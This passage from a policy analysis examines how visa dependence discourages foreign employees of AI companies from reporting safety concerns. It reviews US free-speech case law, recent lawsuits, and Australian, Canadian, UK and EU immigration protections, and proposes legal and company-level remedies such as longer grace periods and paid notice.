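If she has a 10% chance of being fired for speaking and, once fired, a 36% chance of not finding another sponsor in time, she has a 3.6% chance of having to leave because of her employer. The government would pose as large a threat only if *q* were about 1 in 28. No known case suggests that *q* is anywhere near that high for someone who criticises an AI company. But she will act on her own estimate of *q*, which may be too high because of vague rules and well-publicised deportations.

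The two risks also require different precautions. A confidential report to a regulator should keep *q* very low, while a newspaper article may raise it. Moving to a friendlier company reduces *p* but has no effect on *q*.

### What the First Amendment protects

The Supreme Court said in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech. The government had ordered the deportation of Harry Bridges, an Australian who led a dockworkers' union, over alleged ties to the Communist Party, and the Court overturned the order. Seven years later, in *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy*, the Court let the government deport long-term residents for having once belonged to the party. It has never fully settled how far free speech limits deportation.

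In *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), the Supreme Court held that people in the country unlawfully generally can't fight deportation by arguing that the government singled them out for their views. An engineer who loses her legal status by staying past her grace period could therefore lose this defence.

Applicants abroad are in a much weaker position. In 1969 several American professors invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak at their universities. The government refused to let him in, saying he had broken the conditions of an earlier visit. The professors argued they had a right to hear him, but in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) the Court ruled against them. It held that if officials give a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for keeping someone out, judges will not question it or weigh it against Americans' interest in hearing that person.

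Where the engineer is when officials object to her work can therefore matter a great deal. If the government revokes her visa while she is in San Francisco and tries to deport her on that ground alone, she can contest the revocation in the deportation case. If it revokes the visa while she is visiting her parents in India, there is no deportation case in which to contest it.

The First Amendment doesn't bind private employers. In *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US*, Masnick (2026) uses this principle as the main objection to the State Department's use of the word "censorship", arguing that only the government, or someone acting at its direction, can censor protected speech. If the engineer's company fired her for writing a critical article, she would therefore have to rely on the employment laws against retaliation, unless officials had pressed the company to dismiss her.

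### The professors' case

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025 over the arrest and deportation of foreign students and academics who supported the Palestinians. According to the Free Speech Center's *AAUP v. Rubio*, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled on 30 September 2025 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing non-citizens for their views.

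In January 2026 the judge, William Young, declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also tried to protect the two groups' members from reprisals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Restricts Trump Administration's Ability to Deport Noncitizens for Pro-Palestinian Advocacy* explains that if a member challenged a harmful change to their immigration status, the court would presume that the government was retaliating. The Institute also reports that the appeals court suspended this extra protection.

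Both sides appealed. In an August 2026 brief, AAUP (2026) argued that non-citizens keep their right to political speech even when the government is trying to deport them. AAUP also disputed the government's argument that immigration law prevents an ordinary federal court from hearing the case. ACLU of Maine's *AAUP v. Rubio* listed the appeal as active that month.

Another appeals court has already accepted a similar argument about timing. Mahmoud Khalil, a leader of protests at Columbia University, challenged his detention and deportation as punishment for his speech. In January 2026 the Third Circuit held that he had to wait until he could appeal a final deportation order, even if he suffered harm in the meantime that no later ruling could undo. An engineer in that position might eventually win, but only after losing her job and perhaps being detained for a time.

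### The technology researchers' case

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) brought a challenge more relevant to AI staff when it sued in March over the "censorship" policy. Its members, about 500 in 47 countries, include academics, journalists and research groups.

The government asked the court to dismiss the case in May, arguing that the coalition had suffered no injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026). It also said the policy was aimed at people who helped foreign governments censor Americans, and that courts owed great deference to decisions on visas and deportation. It relied on *Mandel* and on *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. Its lawyer told Boasberg that someone who merely advocated content moderation, with no link to a foreign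 government, had "nothing to fear".

Boasberg asked how this applied to the four non-profit leaders, none of whom the government had linked to any use of foreign state power. The lawyer said he didn't have their full records and that it wasn't fair to judge the policy by their cases. On 14 July 2026 Boasberg suspended the policy, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment by penalising people on one side of a public debate. Foreigners who wanted less moderation faced no comparable penalty. He wrote that even a green card holder on a platform's trust and safety team could reasonably fear for their status.

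The government's claim to discretion is much stronger for visas than for deportation. Boasberg declined to apply the lenient test in *Mandel* partly because the policy also affected people already in the country and the work of an American organisation. He added that the policy would probably fail even under that test, since protected speech is not a legitimate reason for exclusion. A higher court could accept the first point and reject the second, which would leave applicants abroad exposed to visa refusals over their speech.

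The order suspends the policy for everyone, including AI staff with no connection to the coalition. On 4 November Boasberg clarified that the order also covered a paragraph the two sides had disputed, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's docket for *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. But the order lasts only while the case continues, and it doesn't stop the general social media review. Boasberg also declined to bar the government from using information disclosed in the lawsuit for immigration enforcement, reasoning that the suspension had already reduced the danger.

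### Whether people have gone quiet

Nobody appears to have measured how much less non-citizens publish because of these policies. The evidence consists of individual accounts, many of them from people involved in lawsuits. GBH's *Trump is using immigration policy to suppress speech, lawsuit claims* (2026) describes a professor on an H-1B who stopped writing opinion articles and decided against public events for a new book on disinformation. A content moderation expert with a green card switched to more "politically neutral" subjects and stopped travelling abroad.

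The coalition told the court that foreign members had refused to put their names to its annual report, asked it to remove them from its website and stopped signing in at meetings. It couldn't find members willing to speak publicly about the policy. One member swore that they had done only behind-the-scenes advocacy because they feared detention, and that they would be much more likely to return to public work if the policy ended.

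The coalition needed to show harm to sue, and it didn't report what share of its foreign members had withdrawn. But its members resemble AI staff much more closely than the farm and factory workers in the OSHA research do, and some say they stopped specific activities because of their immigration status. Both groups feared the government, so the members' silence can't show how an engineer would respond to the risk that her employer would fire her.

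The July ruling suspended the policy, so the coalition can now test its effect. It could compare how many foreign contributors sign its next report with how many signed the reports before and after December 2025. If they start signing again during the suspension, fear of the policy probably kept them away. If they don't, members may doubt that the suspension will last, or may have moved on to safer subjects.

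## What would make it safer for visa holders to speak out?

The measures likely to help most would let dismissed visa holders stay in the country without first winning a case. Australia and most of the EU already give some sponsored workers up to six months to find another employer. Australia and Canada also let some mistreated workers stay and work without a sponsor. The United States could copy either approach, and AI companies could provide some of the same protection without a change in the law.

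| When it takes effect | Examples | What the worker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | A green card, a visa with no sponsor, a longer grace period, a company's promise of paid notice | Nothing about the report or the dismissal |
| When she complains or loses her job | Australia's Workplace Justice visa, Canada's permit for vulnerable workers, the visa amendment proposed in July 2026 | Some evidence that her employer mistreated her |
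| After she wins | Back pay, reinstatement, fines on the company | Her whole case |

An engineer deciding whether to speak out can rely on any protection in the top row. A protection that starts with a complaint helps her less, because she has to guess whether an official will believe her.

### Australia

Until July 2024, workers on Australia's main employer-sponsored visas had 60 days to find a new sponsor after a job ended. They now have up to 180 days at a time and 365 days over the life of the visa, and they can work for other employers while they look. *Report for the UN Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of slavery* (2024), by IARC, a Sydney legal centre for migrants, called that year's reforms modest. For an AI researcher, the extra time is probably the most valuable reform. She gets it whether she resigns in protest or the company fires her, and she doesn't have to prove why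 the job ended.

In the same month, Australia began a two-year pilot of the Workplace Justice visa, which lets a temporary migrant stay for 6 to 12 months to pursue a claim against an employer. According to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Migration Amendment (Workplace Justice Visa) Regulations 2024* (2024), the aim was to remove the visa-related fears that stop workers from reporting exploitation. Applicants need no sponsor, pay no fee and can work. Family members in Australia can also apply. Employer-sponsored workers are eligible, and IARC's *Workplace Justice Visa Factsheet* (2024) gives the example of a woman on a Temporary Skill Shortage visa.

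An outside body must first certify the claim. The Australian Government's *Migration (Workplace Justice Visa—LIN 24/055) Instrument 2024* (2024) named 18 such bodies: the Fair Work Ombudsman, which regulates workplaces, 13 unions or union federations, and four legal centres. One of the unions represents professional engineers and scientists. A union or legal centre must state that there is prima facie evidence of exploitation, that the worker is committed to pursuing the matter promptly, that someone has the resources to handle it, and that no legal deadline has passed. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Visa protections* explains that the regulator certifies only cases it decides to investigate, and that the immigration department still decides whether to grant the visa.

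The certificate must concern one of eleven kinds of mistreatment, such as underpayment, bullying, unfair dismissal or breaches of workplace safety rules. The list doesn't cover a warning that an AI model could help someone make a weapon, but it might cover being dismissed for giving one. However, Australian law generally bars people who earn above a threshold (A$183,100 in the year to June 2026) from claiming unfair dismissal, unless an industry award or collective agreement covers them. A well-paid researcher would probably need to make a different claim and find a certifier willing to fit it into one of the eleven categories.

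Timing is another obstacle, because a worker can apply only in the last 28 days of her current visa or the 28 days after it ends. *Fair For All Workers* (2026), by the Labour Exploitation Advisory Group, a British coalition that wants a similar visa, pointed out that this gives exploited workers a reason to stay in a bad job until the final month. A dismissed researcher with two years left on her visa would have to rely on the 180 days. If they ran out before her case ended, a companion pilot might stop the department from cancelling her visa while the case continued.

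Few people have used the Workplace Justice visa. The Migrant Workers Centre's *A Little Light in the Darkness* (2026) reported that the centre, one of the four certifying legal centres, received 104 enquiries about the visa between July 2024 and May 2026 and issued 24 certificates, plus three repeat certificates. Thirteen claims had a reported outcome and eight were unresolved. The centre said only that "dozens" of visas had been granted nationally and that the approval rate was high.

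It also interviewed seven of its clients who had received the visa, and all of them said their insecure status had at first discouraged them from speaking out. Rahul, a mechanic with a back injury, said he was refused workers' compensation until the other side realised he was still in Australia and allowed to work. Martina, who had reported sexual harassment at a mine, had no result after a year and had to apply for a second visa. Adem contacted 12 or 13 organisations before one agreed to help.

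These interviews are good evidence that the visa lets people continue claims they would otherwise have dropped, but not that it makes more workers report, because the centre interviewed only people who had already come forward and obtained the visa. An earlier Australian agreement, the Assurance Protocol, gives some reason to doubt that the visa increases reporting. Under the protocol, the immigration department would generally not cancel the visas of workers who had broken a work condition but were helping the Ombudsman. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Breaking the Silence* (2025) found that the protocol had almost no effect on reporting. Perhaps workers had never heard of it, or didn't trust an assurance that left so much to immigration officials' discretion.

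The pilot was due to end in June 2026. The centre wanted the government to make the visa permanent, grant it for at least 12 months and pay the certifiers, who receive no funding for the work.

### Canada

A worker in Canada who loses her job can normally stay, with her status intact, until her work permit expires, though a permit that names one employer doesn't let her work for another. *Open vs. Employer-Specific Work Permits* (2023), from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), describes a policy that lets her start with a new employer sooner than the usual process would.

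Since 2019, workers on these permits who face abuse have also been able to apply for an open work permit, which lets them work for almost any employer. They need neither a new job offer nor the usual assessment of the effect on the local labour market, according to Moving2Canada, an immigration information site. The application is free. IRCC's *Open Work Permit for Vulnerable Workers* (2024) reports that the department received just over 3,500 applications in 2023, approved 58%, and decided four-fifths of cases within 34 days. A US visa holder's 60-day grace period would usually be long enough for a decision at that speed.

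Use of the permit grew from 875 permits in 2021 to 2,040 in 2023 and 9,625 in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Canada's Vulnerable Worker Open Work Permit*, which links the surge to an overhaul of the instructions to officers. The growth could reflect worse treatment of workers, wider knowledge of the permit or more people using it to leave ordinary jobs they dislike.

Critics of such schemes expect workers to file meritless complaints to gain time, and the Canadian figures give them some support. IRCC's *Work permit refusals* (2024) put yearly approval rates between 50% and 62% from 2019 to 2023. It also found that 26% of applications were repeats, often from people whose circumstances hadn't changed. But officers refused about two applications in five, so filing a complaint doesn't guarantee a permit. Some refused applicants may also have suffered abuse that they couldn't document.

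A high refusal rate also weakens the protection for people with good cases. Suppose a dismissed engineer has a 36% chance of not finding a sponsor in time, as in the earlier model with *h* at 0.4. If a permit like Canada's were her only alternative, and the government refused 42% of applicants regardless of the merits of their cases, she would have a 15% chance of having to leave (0.36 × 0.42). If it refused only 10% of genuine cases, her chance would be under 4%.

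Canada has counted reprisals as a form of abuse since 2022, so an engineer whose company punished her for giving a warning might qualify. But an officer who mostly handles cases from farms and restaurants might not know how to assess her evidence.

### A sponsored researcher in London

A researcher at an AI company in London may hold a Skilled Worker visa, the main British visa for sponsored workers. If she is dismissed, the company must tell the Home Office, which normally cuts her permission to stay to 60 days. The 60 days run from the date of the Home Office's letter, so she may get some extra weeks. But she can't start a new sponsored job until the Home Office approves a fresh application, whereas an H-1B holder can start once the new employer files. Citizens Advice's *How work visa design is driving exploitation*, based on 150 cases of migrant care workers, notes that a worker loses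 her sponsorship even if her dismissal was unfair.

British employment law protects workers who report safety risks better than California's SB 53 does. It sets no minimum number of victims and covers workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. A visa holder dismissed for such a report has seven days to ask an employment tribunal to keep her contract in force until it hears the case. If the tribunal agrees, she keeps her pay, but it is unclear whether the Home Office would still consider her sponsored.

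The Global Talent visa removes the problem for those who can get it, because no employer sponsors it. It is open to leading and promising researchers, usually after a body such as the Royal Society endorses them, and lasts up to five years at a time. If Google DeepMind fired a holder, they could stay in the UK and criticise the company, work for a charity or not work at all. An engineer whose best work is confidential may struggle to qualify, as with the American routes that need no employer.

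Campaigners want a British version of Australia's workplace justice visa. It would let exploited workers stay and work while they pursue a claim or take part in an investigation. *Government urged to introduce workplace justice visa* (Workplace Journal, 2025) reported on a study of six countries with employer-sponsored visas, most of which offered exploited workers an immigration route that Britain lacked. *Workplace Justice Visa Amendment* (Mhando, 2026) announced that the MP John McDonnell would propose the British visa as an amendment to the Immigration and Asylum Bill. The Labour Exploitation Advisory Group wants it to have more certifiers than Australia's, a longer application window and a broader definition of exploitation. A dismissed AI researcher might not be able to use the visa unless that definition covered retaliation for warnings about public safety.

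### A sponsored researcher in the EU

The EU Blue Card is a residence permit for highly qualified workers from outside the EU. Under a 2021 directive, a country can't withdraw the card for unemployment until the holder has been out of work for more than three months in total, or six months if she has held it for at least two years. Countries may allow longer. In the first year they may also check a new job before she takes it, which can delay a move by up to 30 days. Denmark and Ireland don't take part in the scheme, and several American AI companies have offices in Ireland.

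The table shows how much the extra time helps, based on the earlier model, in which *h* is a dismissed worker's chance of finding a sponsor in a given month.

| Position | Time to find a new sponsor | No sponsor in time if *h* = 0.2 | No sponsor in time if *h* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B, if DHS abolishes the grace period | None | 100% | 100% |
| H-1B now, or UK Skilled Worker | 60 days | 64% | 36% |
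| EU Blue Card, first two years | 3 months | 51% | 22% |
| EU Blue Card after two years, or Australian sponsored visa | 6 months | 26% | 5% |
| UK Global Talent | No sponsor needed | 0% | 0% |

Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a researcher in Paris who reports that her employer skipped an assessment is reporting a breach. If the company then dismisses her, it must prove it had another reason. She can also ask for temporary relief before the case ends, and in some circumstances the directive protects her if she goes to the press.

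None of this extends her Blue Card. She would have good legal protection for her report and, separately, a fixed period to find a job. Her position would be much like that of the engineer in San Francisco, except that she would have at least a month longer to look.

### The visa amendment of July 2026

The most specific American proposal comes from the analysis that Gitau and colleagues wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA). They want Congress to add immigration protection to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill that would cover warnings about AI dangers. Their amendment would work in four steps:

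1. If a company withdrew or failed to renew its petition for an employee's temporary status because she had made a protected report, that would count as retaliation.
2. The employee would show DHS documents proving what she had reported and what the company did next.
3. If these made a credible case that retaliation had ended her status, or was about to, DHS would have to give her permission to work and a stay of removal (a pause on deportation) for up to two years.
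4. DHS could renew both for as long as her complaint was pending.

They would also extend the bill's general ban on retaliation to "any action affecting the covered individual's immigration status". The ban would then apply if a company withdrew an engineer's I-140 or stopped work on her PERM application.

Gitau and colleagues argue that a visa holder needs protection as soon as she files a complaint, because she can't wait for investigators to finish. The engineer fired on 11 December would run out of time to stay in the country long before her trial. If she could stay and work until then, the company would also gain nothing by dragging out the case.

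This structure comes from the POWER Act (Protect Our Workers from Exploitation and Retaliation), which members of Congress have introduced several times over more than a decade without success. The bill was meant mainly for workers in disputes over pay and conditions, including those with no legal status. It would let a worker who filed a workplace claim get a stay of removal and a work permit until the claim was resolved. The amendment would apply the same idea to people who warn about AI.

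However, its wording has gaps. The first grant depends on DHS accepting the employee's evidence, and a pending complaint matters only for renewals. DHS also has no deadline to decide. If the engineer applied on 21 December and DHS worked as fast as Canada usually does, she would have an answer by about 24 January. If it took six months, she would be out of status and unable to work for most of that time. A provisional permit that began on the day she applied would solve this.

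A stay of removal also doesn't give the worker lawful status. Someone who has been out of status for more than 180 days since her last admission generally can't get an employment-based green card from inside the country. An engineer who spent two years on a stay under the amendment could win her case and still have to go abroad for a visa. The amendment doesn't mention spouses or children, though Australia's scheme covers them. Congress could fix both problems by treating the whole family as having lawful status while the complaint is pending.

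### Objections to protection on filing

An engineer who expected to be laid off could send the Attorney General a hasty warning first to get two years of work permission. To guard against this, the amendment requires documents showing that the employer took action after a protected report. Congress could add Australia's requirement that an outside body find prima facie evidence. It could also borrow from earlier versions of the POWER Act, which let the government oppose a stay by showing, among other things, that the worker had filed in bad faith to delay removal.

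Some weak claims would still succeed. Suppose AI companies dismissed 100 sponsored workers in a year, five of them for speaking out. All five filed complaints, and 20 of the others filed weak ones. A lenient process that approved 90% of the genuine claims and 20% of the weak ones would protect four or five whistleblowers and four people who didn't deserve it. A strict process that approved 60% of the genuine claims and 5% of the weak ones would protect three whistleblowers and one other person. The lenient process seems better here, since its main drawback is that about three more people, whom the government has already screened and allowed to work, stay somewhat longer.

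A more serious problem is that the protection depends on the immigration authorities. The amendment says that DHS "shall" grant protection, but it lets DHS decide whether the evidence is credible, and the same department has proposed abolishing the grace period. Australia's Assurance Protocol suggests that workers may not come forward if they have to trust immigration officials. Congress could let the Labor Department or a judge assess the evidence and leave DHS only to issue the permit. A hostile department could still delay the permit, so the engineer would need a right to challenge the delay in court.

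Others worry that a permit to work for any employer would let foreign engineers compete for jobs that Americans want. But these engineers already had jobs in the same labour market, and very few people would receive the permit. Protecting them may even help their American colleagues. The Australian government introduced its visa partly because the exploitation of migrants can push down pay and conditions for everyone. Low pay is rarely the problem at AI companies, so colleagues there would benefit more from hearing warnings that the engineers would otherwise have kept to themselves.

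Gitau and colleagues also proposed stronger penalties for companies that lose retaliation cases. The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and managers who knowingly retaliated could go to prison. A company with $20 billion in revenue would risk a $200 million fine per violation, which could deter it from retaliating. But a manager who was confident of persuading a court that the dismissal was for poor performance would have less to fear. The fine also wouldn't enable the engineer to return from India.

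### More time, or no sponsor at all

A longer grace period would avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody would have to judge a complaint. In 2023, members of a presidential advisory commission recommended extending it to 180 days. At *h* = 0.4, the extension would cut the chance of not finding a sponsor in time from 36% to 5%. It would help people who resigned in protest and people with no proof of retaliation, and it would remove the reason to file a weak complaint.

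The main objection to a longer grace period is the one DHS makes to the existing 60 days, that someone admitted to do a job shouldn't stay once the job has ended. But a visa holder can't work during the grace period until a new employer files a petition and promises to pay the required wage. Employers also benefit from the time. Shen, writing for the Chamber of Commerce, argued that it lets them hire people the immigration system has already vetted, who might otherwise go to competitors abroad. That gives a longer grace period a powerful supporter that a whistleblower visa may lack, although in late 2026 the Chamber was only trying to keep the existing 60 days.

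A visa with no sponsor would go further. In a submission to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, the Migrant Workers Centre (2026) proposed replacing employer sponsorship with temporary visas that let workers in shortage occupations nominate themselves. After two years, they could apply for permanent residence, again without a sponsor.

The United States could take a smaller step for people in the green card queue. DHS created the compelling-circumstances permit by regulation, so it could issue a new rule dropping the compelling-circumstances requirement and giving a work permit to anyone with an approved I-140 and no green card available. The Indian engineer with the 2016 approval could then leave or lose her job without needing another sponsor. Newer staff wouldn't benefit until USCIS approved their petitions.

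Opponents could say that such workers would not be covered by the wage rules that protect Americans from competition with lower-paid workers. But it is harder to underpay someone who can leave, and in the Canadian research, pay rose once workers had permanent residence.

### What an AI company can do alone

A company can give its sponsored staff more time to find a new sponsor by promising them paid notice. Three months of notice followed by the grace period would give a dismissed engineer about five months to search. If she has a 40% chance of finding a sponsor each month (*h* = 0.4), her chance of not finding one in time would fall from 36% to 8%. For an engineer paid $400,000 a year, the notice would cost the company $100,000 in salary. The Alphabet Workers Union has asked Google for something similar in layoffs, but an engineer who speaks out needs the promise to cover individual dismissals.

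A company that no longer trusts an employee near its models could cut off her access on the first day and keep paying her while she stays home. The government might count her employment as ending when she stopped work, so the company could give her occasional duties that don't require access to confidential systems. The company would also want an exception for serious misconduct, such as theft or violence. The exception would have to be narrow, because a manager could otherwise treat a leak to a regulator as misconduct.

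Early green card sponsorship takes longer to help, but its protection lasts longer. If a company starts PERM in an engineer's first month, she could have an approved I-140 by about the end of her second year, at early 2025 review times. If it waits two years, she may not have one until her fourth. The company could also promise never to withdraw an approved I-140, even if it dismisses her within 180 days of the approval. This would cost it nothing and would preserve her ability to get H-1B extensions past the sixth year through another employer. Staff with secure priority dates are more likely to leave, which will worry some managers, but being able to leave also makes it safer for them to disagree.

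Companies on the government's PERM suspension list can't sponsor green cards through PERM. Like any other company, they can still support an engineer's self-petition by paying an outside lawyer, asking senior scientists for reference letters, and deciding how the engineer may describe confidential work to USCIS. They should ask for the letters early, since a manager is unlikely to praise an engineer after a dispute.

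A written commitment would make all of this more dependable. A whistleblowing policy could promise that:

- raising a concern will not delay or end sponsorship
- someone outside the employee's chain of command will approve any decision to withdraw a petition or stop a green card case
- dismissed visa holders will receive a fixed period of paid notice, whatever the reason given for the dismissal
- the company will pay for an immigration lawyer who represents only the employee.

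The last promise deals with a common conflict of interest. The lawyer who files an H-1B petition usually represents both the company and the worker, so can't easily advise the worker on protecting herself from the company.

No AI company is publicly known to have made such a commitment. The Information reported that OpenAI had updated its policy on whistleblower complaints, following similar steps by Anthropic, and that this could put pressure on other developers. A ban on retaliation in such a policy might implicitly cover sponsorship. But an engineer would have to argue that her employer neglected her PERM application in retaliation, whereas a promise to file within 60 days of her joining would be easy to check.

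A company can also break or rewrite its own policy. The promises would be safer in employment contracts, where a court could enforce them, although a ruling could still come after the visa holder has to leave the country. The promises may help most by preventing disputes, because a manager who needs outside approval to stop a green card case can't quietly let it lapse.

### Lawyers, money and a standby sponsor

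Independent support is most useful before a visa holder says anything. AIWI runs a Contact Hub that helps AI company insiders find specialist lawyers, often free of charge, and offers defence grants to whistleblowers. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The engineer could use Third Opinion to find out whether the fault in the test is as serious as she thinks. A lawyer who knows both employment and immigration law could then tell her whom to report to, which documents she may lawfully keep, and whether to file a self-petition first.

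The Australian interviews suggest how much such help matters once a dispute begins. Several people spent heavily before they found free advice, and one reached the centre too late to claim unfair dismissal. An AI engineer probably has more savings, but her deadline is just as short.

A grant can pay a dismissed safety researcher's rent and legal fees, but it can't give her immigration status. A fund could help with that by arranging in advance for a non-profit research group to hire dismissed researchers at short notice. A researcher whom the government has already counted against the H-1B cap could start as soon as the group filed its petition. The job would have to be real and pay the required wage, and the group would need the Labor Department's certification before filing, so it would have to prepare before a researcher needed the job. Many safety groups want people with experience inside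 the leading companies, so they would be hiring her to do work they already need, which is a reply to the objection that donors would be paying for an immigration workaround.
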